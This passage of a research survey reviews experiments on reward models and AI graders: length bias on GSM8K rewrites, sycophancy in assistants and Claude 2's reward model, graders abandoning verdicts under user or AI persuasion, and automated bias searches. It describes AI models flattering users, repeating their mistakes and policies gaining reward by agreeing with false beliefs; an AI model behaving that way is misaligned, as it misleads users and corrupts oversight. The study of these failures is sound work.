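Math problems make it easier to keep quality fixed, since a solution can triple in length and still reach the right answer. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same final answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

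Each reward model scored all three solutions. The experiment compares how often the model scored the concise correct solution above the incorrect one with how often it scored the verbose correct solution above the incorrect one. The problems and incorrect solutions are the same in both cases, so an unbiased model should succeed equally often.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change (points) | Pooled correlation of length and score |
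|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |

The DeBERTa reward model, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, favors longer answers. It did no better than chance when solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% on the verbose solutions doesn't reflect any skill at mathematics. It would presumably have chosen padded wrong solutions about as often, although the experiment did not include any.

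The four newer models erred in the other direction. On at least 25% of problems, AllenAI's model ranked the concise correct solution above the wrong one but ranked a padded version of the same solution below the wrong one. A developer who used this model to select answers would discard correct answers because they were wordy.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the curation seems to have gone too far. This is plausible, and Fein and colleagues note that Bu and colleagues had already seen existing length corrections overshoot. But the experiment compares finished models that differ in many ways. Showing that curation caused the reversal would require training the same model on curated and uncurated data.

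The design also has a gap, because each verbose solution is a single rewrite. A small model that writes 477 words has more chances to make an error in the working than one that writes 171. A capable reward model would be right to deduct points for such an error, while DeBERTa might not detect it. Shortening the verbose solutions again, as in RATE, would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of errors. If the re-shortened solutions still lost, length would not be the reason.

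The last column of the table comes from a different dataset, RewardBench 2, where Fein and colleagues correlated length with score across all prompts. All five correlations are positive, so a correction based on them would worsen the bias of the four newer models. Within-prompt correlations are less misleading but still don't reveal the newer models' bias. Among 64 sampled solutions to the same GSM8K question, the average correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the others, possibly because ordinary samples seldom differ in length by a factor of three, so the penalty on heavy padding hardly shows. Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias by removing a length-related direction from the models' internal activations.

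The average change across the five models is −4.8 points, but this isn't representative of any of them. Even the three Skywork models, which share a training pipeline but have different underlying language models, have penalties ranging from 7.5 to 13.9 points. Developers therefore have to test the specific reward model they use, and retest it after an update.

### The accuracy gap

Without rewritten answers, a tester can still split human-labelled pairs by which answer was longer, as Zhao and colleagues did. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, turn that comparison into a single number for graders of answers about images:

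$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{better answer is longer}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{better answer is shorter}}$$

A positive gap suggests that the grader favours long answers, and a negative gap suggests that it favours short ones. A grader that always picked the longer answer would have a gap of 100 points. Zhao and colleagues' standard Gemma reward model had a gap of 33.3 points (80.9% minus 47.6%), and their correction reduced the gap to 2.7 points.

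The gap is still a correlation, because the two groups contain different pairs. For example, a grader that ignores length might catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 60% of subtle ones. The worse answer might have an obvious mistake in 80% of the pairs where the longer answer is better, but in only 20% of the pairs where the shorter one is, with subtle mistakes in the rest. The grader's accuracy would then be 84% in the first group and 66% in the second, an 18-point gap without any length bias.

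Fein and colleagues avoid this by using the same problems and wrong solutions throughout, so the changes in their table come close to measuring the causal effect of length on accuracy. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, include the long wrong answers that Fein and colleagues left out. Their benchmark for graders of visual reasoning has 1,610 pairs for testing length bias, some with a long correct answer and a short incorrect one, and others with the reverse. They report that length bias persists even in proprietary models such as the GPT series.

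A third group of pairs compares a bare "Final Answer: X" with a long, persuasive but incorrect chain of reasoning. These pairs come from questions for which none of the models Chen and colleagues sampled produced a correct chain of reasoning. A grader that picks the long answer may be biased or just unable to solve the problem. Counting only questions that the grader answers correctly on its own would separate these two explanations.

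### Flipping a preference

Counterfactual pairs can also show which existing preferences depend on length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) took pairs of answers from a large preference dataset and had GPT-4o-mini write several versions of each answer. One set of rewrites keeps the content the same and changes the length by adding or removing filler and repeated sentences. The other set keeps the length roughly the same and changes the content, for example by dropping a detail or substituting a fact. A small classifier then checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

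A preference flips if the reward model scored answer A above answer B, but reverses the order once A or B has a different length and the same content. Kim and colleagues calculate the share of comparisons that flip:

$$F(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of flipped preferences}}{\text{number of counterfactual comparisons}}$$

They call a pair length-biased if $F$ is above 0.5. Suppose the padded answer about boiling water scores 1.7 and the short one 1.5. If four trimmed versions of the padded answer score 1.3, 1.4, 1.45 and 1.6, three of the four score below the short answer, so $F$ is 0.75 and the pair counts as length-biased.

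By this rule, a reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA was biased on 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.4%. Kim and colleagues deliberately sampled pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so this figure does not estimate how often length decides a preference in general. Some flips may also have little to do with length, because each comparison sets a rewritten answer against an original one, and almost any rewrite can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores. Paraphrasing answers without changing their length would show how many flips to expect from rewriting alone.

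Kim and colleagues then retrained reward models on the flipped pairs, with the preference reversed, and on pairs of equal length that differed in quality. They tested the models on Chatbot Arena votes that favored a much shorter answer. The original model agreed with 24.9% of these votes, and the fully retrained version with 49.3%. Retraining largely removed the bias against short answers, but the model still did no better than guessing on these pairs.

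Retraining barely improved the model's general accuracy. On the first version of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. The original model may have relied heavily on length for the chat questions, where the better answer is often the fuller one. If so, retraining removed a misleading cue without teaching the model much about quality.

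The policies trained on these reward models still improved. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate rose from 28.5% with the original reward model to 32.6% with the retrained one, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The average answer became 45% shorter. These gains are surprising for a reward model so close to chance on the benchmark, but the benchmark's pairs may have little in common with the answers a small policy writes.

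### Length and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that graders mostly don't reward length as such. They divide the quality that a grader perceives in answer $z$ to instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measure with an entropy formula. Longer answers usually win comparisons because they usually contain more information.

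In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval instructions in different styles and then compared each answer with its standard one. Pasting the standard answer three times tripled its length without adding information. The tripled answer won less than half the time, though a grader that only counted words would have chosen it. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost more often than they won. Detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons, and concise ones won 16.0%.

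They also asked for answers of specific lengths:

| Words requested | Average words | Information per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate fell for the longest answers, although measured information still rose with length. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. But they did not measure desirability separately here, so the theory can explain any result, because one can attribute a long answer's win to more information and its loss to lower desirability.

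Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score GPT-4's concise, standard and detailed answers. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. They describe this as length bias, but by their own argument it could just as well be a preference for information, which many users share. Adding padding that contains no new information is a better test for length bias. Pasting an answer three times is a crude version of this test because a grader can penalise obvious repetition and still reward smoother padding, like that in the boiling-water example.

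Another way to control for length is to compare answers with a reference of similar length. Hu and colleagues did this for Tülu 2 models before and after training on preference pairs. The training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.7 points against the standard references and by 3.2 points against the length-matched ones. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 8.3 and 7.0 points. So most of the improvement was not due to length, provided that GPT-4's references were equally good at every length.

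A preference for informative answers can be a bias when the information is false. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which of two answers about an image was more informative, without seeing the image. They then compared each grader's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on the other pairs. On one benchmark, the difference was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the difference remained after they equalised the lengths of the answers (44.6 and 33.7 points). It could partly arise because the other pairs were harder to judge. But removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point, which suggests that it was judging mainly by the text. Graders that chose a detailed wrong answer also often gave the right one when asked the question directly.

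Much of the evidence for length bias with quality held fixed comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as grade-school problems, where extra explanation cannot make a correct result more correct. In open-ended writing, the value of detail depends on the reader, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure there. A tester can still partly separate information from length by adding different material to the same answer. For example, the tester could add thirty words to the short answer about pasta, either explaining how a pressure cooker solves the problem or repeating what the answer already says. A grader that rewards information would raise its score only for the explanation, so an equal increase for both versions shows that it is rewarding length.

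## Controlled experiments on agreement and flattery

Agreement is easier to isolate than length, because a test can keep every answer word for word and change only the opinion in the user's prompt. Testing for length bias requires rewriting the answer, which usually changes more than its length.

### The Anthropic experiments of 2023

Most later work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which first measured three kinds of sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Feedback sycophancy is how much more often an assistant gives favourable comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it. Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer. A hesitant wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Mimicry sycophancy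 is how often an assistant repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem by John Donne to Sylvia Plath, even though it names the right poet when asked. The assistants also backed down when challenged. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause there. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human choices from the labels:

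$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on how the two answers compare on feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The fit assumed at the start that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

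Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of whether an answer was chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, but the regression separates truthfulness from agreement only as well as GPT-4 could recognise truthful answers. If GPT-4 missed some correct answers that annotators recognised, and users were mostly right, part of the effect of truthfulness would appear as an effect of agreement.

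Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model directly, the one that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a question set and a podcast and the rest from GPT-4, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 thought each one was to be true. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One example is the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model scored three kinds of reply:

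- a sycophantic reply, which defends the belief with convincing detail (in the example, NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white);
- a bare truthful reply, which only tells the user that the belief seems wrong;
- a helpful truthful reply, which also explains why.

The sycophantic reply beat the bare truthful one 95% of the time. A reward model that scored replies on detail alone could produce the same result, because the bare reply is a single short sentence and the sycophantic one is a paragraph of apparent information. The comparison with the helpful truthful reply is fairer, and there the truthful reply usually won. But on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic reply won 45% of the time.

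Even this comparison favours the sycophantic side. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception and used a reward model to keep the best, to test how the Claude 2 reward model would handle a capable, persuasive policy. The 45% is therefore a stress-test result, not an estimate of how often ordinary agreement beats ordinary correction. The hardest misconceptions are also the ones Claude 2 was most likely to judge true, so a reward model with similar knowledge may simply have been wrong about them.

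People had trouble with the same pairs. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between each sycophantic reply and the helpful truthful one. On the hardest misconceptions, the average worker chose the sycophantic reply more than 35% of the time, and taking a majority of the five votes made this less common. The workers were not the users who held the beliefs, so they had no reason to feel flattered. Their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can persuade a reader who cannot check it, which can also bias training data toward sycophantic replies.

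Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers per prompt (best-of-N sampling). They made a second scorer from the same model by asking in each prompt for truthful answers that ignore the user's false beliefs. Selecting with the ordinary reward model consistently led to more sycophantic answers than selecting with the prompted version. So the model already contained the information needed to select more truthful answers, but its ordinary score gave that information too little weight. Yet best-of-N with the ordinary reward model reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry compared with taking a single random answer.

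A harder version sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic reply highest about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which picks a truthful reply whenever there is one, would have picked a sycophantic reply less than 25% of the time. So for at least half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one.

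During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose while answer sycophancy barely changed. Mimicry had fallen under best-of-N sampling with the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that agreement is only one of several things that raise the reward model's score, so more optimisation can raise or lower a particular kind of sycophancy.

### Agreement with right and wrong suggestions

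Fein and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on the five reward models whose length bias they had measured. They took multiple-choice questions from four datasets of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and added to each prompt a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. The candidate answers were equally plain ("The answer is ..."), so none could score higher by being longer or better written. They kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing.

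| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column, where the user is wrong, and 100% in the second, where the user is right. Both columns are needed because a model that always rewarded disagreement would have a perfect score in the first, and one that always rewarded agreement would have a perfect score in the second. The difference between the columns identifies both of these models, since each would score 0, but it doesn't show which errors a model makes. AllenAI's model and the small Skywork model have almost the same difference, although AllenAI's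 rewards agreement far more often in both cases.

A simple model of the scores explains AllenAI's results. Suppose the correct answer outscores the wrong one by some margin when the user expresses no opinion, and any answer that matches the user's suggestion gains a fixed bonus. If the bonus is 1 and the margins on three questions are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, suggesting the wrong answer makes it score higher on the first two questions but not on the third. Suggesting the correct answer only widens its lead, so it scores higher on all three. A reward model like this would score every correct suggestion above the alternative, but would do the same for a wrong suggestion only when the bonus exceeds the margin. For AllenAI's model, that would be on 58% of questions.

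The model's 99.6% is therefore no evidence that it can tell good suggestions from bad ones, because it already ranked those answers first without a suggestion. Its results on the questions it got wrong unaided support the same explanation. On those, a correct suggestion led it to rank the right answer first between 70% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the range was 27% to 50%.

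The bonus does not explain every result in the table. On 10.7% of questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored another answer above the user's correct suggestion, although it had scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. The extra sentence in the prompt may simply disturb its scores, or training against sycophancy may have led it to deduct points for agreement, much as newer reward models deduct points for length. Adding a neutral sentence instead, such as a remark about where the user found the question, would show how many verdicts change when there is no opinion to agree with.

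DeBERTa agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so whether a suggestion was correct had no visible effect on its choice. Many of its correct unaided answers may have been lucky guesses. The filter can't remove those, because random guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time.

The filter still matters because without it, the first column would also count questions on which the reward model would have ranked the user's wrong answer first anyway. Sharma and colleagues did not use such a filter, which would tend to remove items like their hardest misconceptions.

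One drawback is that each model ends up with its own set of questions. A strong model's set includes difficult questions that a weak model's set leaves out, and the strong model's margin on these may be small, so the columns are not strictly comparable between models. The mix of subjects also affects the results. AllenAI's model agreed with a wrong suggestion on 75.6% of the grade-school mathematics questions but on 26.5% of a set of general-knowledge questions. Fein and colleagues also found that the linear correction that worked for length did not work for agreement.

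### Graders that change their verdict

AI graders can also be swayed when someone states an opinion about the verdict itself. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) studied whether it matters how that opinion is presented. They gave eight models 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets and collected cases where a model's answer differed from another model's. The first model was right in about half of these cases.

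They then presented the same disagreement in different forms. As a grader, the model saw its own answer and the other answer side by side and picked the more accurate one. In conversation, the model gave its answer and the user rebutted it. Kim and Khashabi report how often the model switched, separately for right and wrong first answers. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Form of the disagreement | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
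|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a grader | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Rebuttal with the answer only, formally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is ..." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be ..." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The models gave up right answers more often when the full argument came in a user's reply than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison. The rate rose from 13.4% to 23.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 43.4% to 80.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, falling from 35.7% to 26.8%. The models also corrected more of their wrong answers in conversation, but this increase was smaller, so the gap between the two rates narrowed from 24.6 points side by side to 21.1 points after a full rebuttal.

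Wording made more difference than argument. The models abandoned three-quarters of their right answers after the flat assertion "The answer should be ...", which gives no reasons. They abandoned 16.4% after a formal rebuttal that also gave only an answer. That rebuttal included a request to weigh the new answer against the earlier analysis, so part of the contrast may come from the request rather than the tone. The quality of the argument also mattered. Kim and Khashabi had another model score 319 pairs of arguments out of 25, and successful rebuttals scored on average 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning, while failed ones scored 2.6 points lower.

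These models answered questions and then judged their own answers. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, applied the same pressure to nine newer models working as graders. The graders decided whether texts were unsafe, toxic, written by AI or politically evasive, giving either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 5. A user then challenged the verdict for ten turns. On the 1–5 scale, only changes of at least two points counted.

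| Challenge | Yes-or-no, turn 1 | Yes-or-no, turn 10 | 1–5 scale, turn 1 | 1–5 scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented agreement among reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Persuasion by another AI model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

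For comparison, the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. These uninformative changes altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts in these tests, 2%, but was the fourth most easily swayed of the nine graders under sustained pressure. After a single scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%.

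Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved the verdict away from it, as did 70% of the changes when another AI model was doing the persuading. The Meta researchers read this as sycophancy overpowering honest reassessment. The figures show that the pressure lowered accuracy, but they don't quite establish that interpretation, because random changes could produce similar figures. If 60% of a grader's first verdicts on yes-or-no items were right and it then changed some of them at random, 60% of the changes would be for the worse. Separate rates of change for right and wrong first verdicts, which Kim and Khashabi report, would show whether the graders were better than random at deciding when to give in.

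The absolute rates also come from items chosen to be borderline. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 points lower, although persuasion by another model worked just as well. The study did not compare the graders with people under the same pressure. The researchers point out that most AI graders give one verdict and receive no reply. The result matters most where a grader handles appeals, or where the model it supervises can dispute its verdicts.

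An opinion in the prompt can sway a grader even when there is no conversation. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. In a separate test on a company's labelled data, a wrong earlier label changed 10.18% of correct judgements to the same wrong label. Instructing the grader to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall shift in scores. The exact value of the earlier score seemed to matter less than its presence, so a grader may be reacting mainly to being told that someone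 has already rejected the text.

Evidence is mixed on whether claims about majority opinion sway AI graders. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted false statements that most people favoured the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply on human preference data, though reasoning models held up better on factual questions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no such bias in the five 2026 AI graders it tested, though appeals to authority still swayed them. In *Jagged Judges*, however, the most effective opening challenge to a grader's verdict was a false claim that reviewers agreed it was wrong. Timing could explain the difference, because a majority opinion in the original prompt is one more item to weigh, whereas reviewers who object to a finished verdict are asking the grader to reverse it. The borderline items in *Jagged Judges*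 probably contributed too.

### Accepting wrong answers too readily

Some graders approve wrong answers even when nobody has expressed an opinion. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students and then check one another's feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

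Overall accuracy hides this leniency, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader with rates of 96% and 25% is right about 91% of the time, which is slightly worse than approving everything. The harm appears when the answers get worse. If $g$ is the share of valid answers, $v^+$ the share of valid answers that the grader approves and $v^-$ the share of invalid ones that it rejects, then the share it approves overall is:

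$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

With the same rates, a policy whose answers are valid 92.5% of the time appears to be at 94%. A policy whose answers are valid only 60% of the time appears to be at 88%. (This assumes that the grader's two rates stay the same for every policy, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.)

Jain and colleagues call this an agreeableness bias, but the grader is agreeing with the answer, not with a user. A grader that approves the agreeable answer about boiling water may be rewarding agreement with the user, or it may approve nearly any answer. A useful control is an answer that is wrong and contradicts the user, such as a claim that water boils at the same temperature everywhere and pasta always takes equally long to cook. A lenient grader would approve both wrong answers, while a sycophantic one would favour the answer that sides with the user.

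### When agreement or warmth is appropriate

Every test so far depends on knowing which answer is right. Without that knowledge, a grader that changes its mind may be doing the sensible thing. *BASIL* (2025) makes this objection to tests that count how often a model switches, because a user's view can be valid evidence. Suppose a grader is 70% confident in answer A over answer B, users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time, and this user suggests B. The odds in favour of B become:

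$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.7$$

The probability of B is therefore 63%, so the grader should switch. If it had been 95% confident in A, the probability of B would be only 17%, and switching would be a mistake. Fein and colleagues' filter requires the right answer to come first, but not by a large margin, so some of the switches in their table could be reasonable.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives this view some support for models that write answers. The models' answers shifted towards claims from every source tested, and shifted further when the source was more trustworthy. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often, which is hard to explain as a tendency to please the user. A tester could adapt the design for graders by attributing the same suggestion to the user in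 one prompt and to a stranger in another.

However, even reasonable deference is a problem in a reward model. The policy gets the same prompt, including the user's suggestion. If the reward model adds points for matching that suggestion, the policy can score higher by repeating what the user believes, and it will do so even when the user is wrong.

Wording also affects the rates. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that SycEval, a popular benchmark, changes the timing and strength of the user's objections together, so a result can't be attributed to either one. It also cites earlier work in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. A single agreement rate therefore applies to a grader under one script, and a tester comparing two graders has to use the same script for both.

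A test needs a stated norm in place of an answer key when no answer is right or wrong, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three separate benchmarks. The factual benchmark has an answer key. In the opinion benchmark, the user describes a background and beliefs, and the model chooses between two positions. In the personal advice benchmark, GPT-4o checks whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's account of the situation. Under this last norm, comforting someone after a death and praising a reckless plan both count as validation.

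*FIGS* (2026) is designed to allow empathy. It instructs the grader to check whether sentences the user could copy and act on, such as those in a draft email or a diagnosis, give the user more credit, or someone else more blame, than the conversation supports. A sympathetic reply can pass this check, but one that includes an email blaming a colleague on the user's word alone should fail. Testers may disagree with this norm, but they can do so openly because it is explicit.

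A tester can measure a grader's response to flattery with counterfactual pairs that differ only in a compliment. The tester adds "sharp question" to the short answer about boiling water and to a wrong answer of the same length, then has the grader score all four versions. A small gain for both may be harmless, since many users like a friendly tone. At a minimum, the compliment must never lift the wrong answer above the right one, a norm like the one Fein and colleagues use for length. The tester should try many compliments and questions. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, some changes of emotional tone reversed almost every AI grader's verdict while others reversed almost none, and the choice of prompt accounted for 90% of the variation.

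## Automated searches for biases, and probes inside reward models

Each experiment so far tests for a suspected bias, such as length or agreement, so it can't reveal a bias that nobody thought to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing, which few testers would have thought to check for. It also often favours answers with made-up content.

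Researchers still have to name the bias they are probing for, but probes examine the reward model's internal activations as well as its scores. Probes can show whether the bias depends on a simple internal signal that a developer could remove.

### How BiasScope searches

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, search for biases in AI graders that compare two answers. They start with a list of seven known biases and use a second model, the teacher, to extend it. Each round has five steps:

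1. The teacher takes pairs in which one answer is known to be better. It rewrites the worse answer to show a bias drawn at random from the list, while trying to keep the answer's conclusion the same.
2. The grader compares each pair and explains its choice.
3. Where the grader chose wrongly, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations and names a bias that could account for each mistake. It then merges similar proposals and drops any already on the list.
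5. On a separate set of pairs, the teacher rewrites every worse answer to show the proposed bias. If the grader makes more errors than on the original pairs, the bias joins the list for the next round.

Suppose a grader prefers the agreeable answer about boiling water and explains that this answer engages warmly with the user's idea. The teacher might propose that the grader is biased towards warmth. The grader's explanation may not be the real reason for its choice, so the last step tests the proposal by making wrong answers to other questions warmer.

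The proposals came from RewardBench, and the validation pairs from JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs that each have one objectively correct answer. After up to four rounds, the seven open models tested as graders had between 14 and 48 validated biases each. These biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family had fewer biases, with 48 for the smallest, 27 for the next and 19 for the largest. The count also depends on the teacher, since the usual teacher found 29 biases in Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller one found 9.

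### False discoveries

The detailed results for one grader, Qwen3-8B, show how much the 14 validated biases differ in strength. These are five of them:

| Bias added to the wrong answers | Error rate | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pairs) | 36.7% | – |
| Elaboration | 46.8% | 10.1 |
| Explanation | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| Length | 43.5% | 6.8 |
| Stereotype | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| Moral licensing | 37.1% | 0.4 |

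The rise in errors for moral licensing, in which good conduct seems to excuse bad, was two or three pairs out of 620. The bias passed because BiasScope accepts any rise. When Lai and colleagues measured the error rate on the original pairs again in later rounds, it was 37.1%, and moral licensing would have failed against that baseline.

Under this rule, a proposal with no effect has roughly an even chance of passing. If the rewriting changes 60 verdicts at random, the number of errors will typically rise or fall by about eight, or 1.3 percentage points. Of 40 such proposals, about 20 would pass. A significance test at the usual 5% level would let through about two, and dividing the threshold by the number of proposals would usually exclude them all. A count of validated biases is therefore hard to interpret without the number of proposals tested. The large effects in the table are much larger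 than this noise, but Lai and colleagues measured them on the same pairs they used to select the biases, which tends to exaggerate them. A third set of pairs would give a fairer estimate.

Rewriting has side effects that can cause false discoveries, and a significance test would not catch them. The length experiments had the same problem. A capable teacher may make any wrong answer more persuasive, whatever bias it is supposed to add, and it can also correct a wrong answer by accident. In a check on three rewritten datasets, the share of pairs whose two answers were equivalent rose from 6.6% to 8.5%. This increase is small compared with the effect of elaboration, but it could account for the whole effect of moral licensing.

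Several discoveries may also be the same bias under different names. The list for Qwen3-8B includes elaboration, explanation, information, "educational value" and "educational" biases, all of which could describe a preference for more explanation. Lai and colleagues tested the role of length by cutting rewritten answers back to their original length. For Llama, rewriting had raised the error rate on RewardBench from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting the answers brought it down to 27.9%. They conclude that length is not the only cause, which is fair, but most of the increase disappeared with the extra text. (Cutting also removes the ends of answers, which probably makes them less convincing.)

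Some of the discoveries may not be biases. In a separate run, the search reported a "factual error bias" in Qwen2.5-7B, meaning a tendency to accept inaccurate information. Zhou and colleagues would class this as an error rather than a bias. Their benchmark excludes many such cases by counting only pairs that the grader judged correctly before the bias was added.

The stronger biases found by these searches seem to affect other graders too. Lai and colleagues rewrote the JudgeBench answers using ten biases found in the smallest Qwen model, then kept the pairs that a larger Qwen model misjudged whichever answer came first. After people removed pairs with equivalent answers, 1,178 remained. GPT-4o's error rate was 36.7% on the original benchmark and 74.7% on the new one. The new pairs were chosen because another model misjudged them, so the second figure does not estimate how often GPT-4o would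 be misled in ordinary use.

### Explanations that survive a test in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) applies a stricter test to explanations of a reward model's scores. A language model reads a prompt and two answers, then suggests a feature that might explain why the reward model scored one answer higher. Another model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

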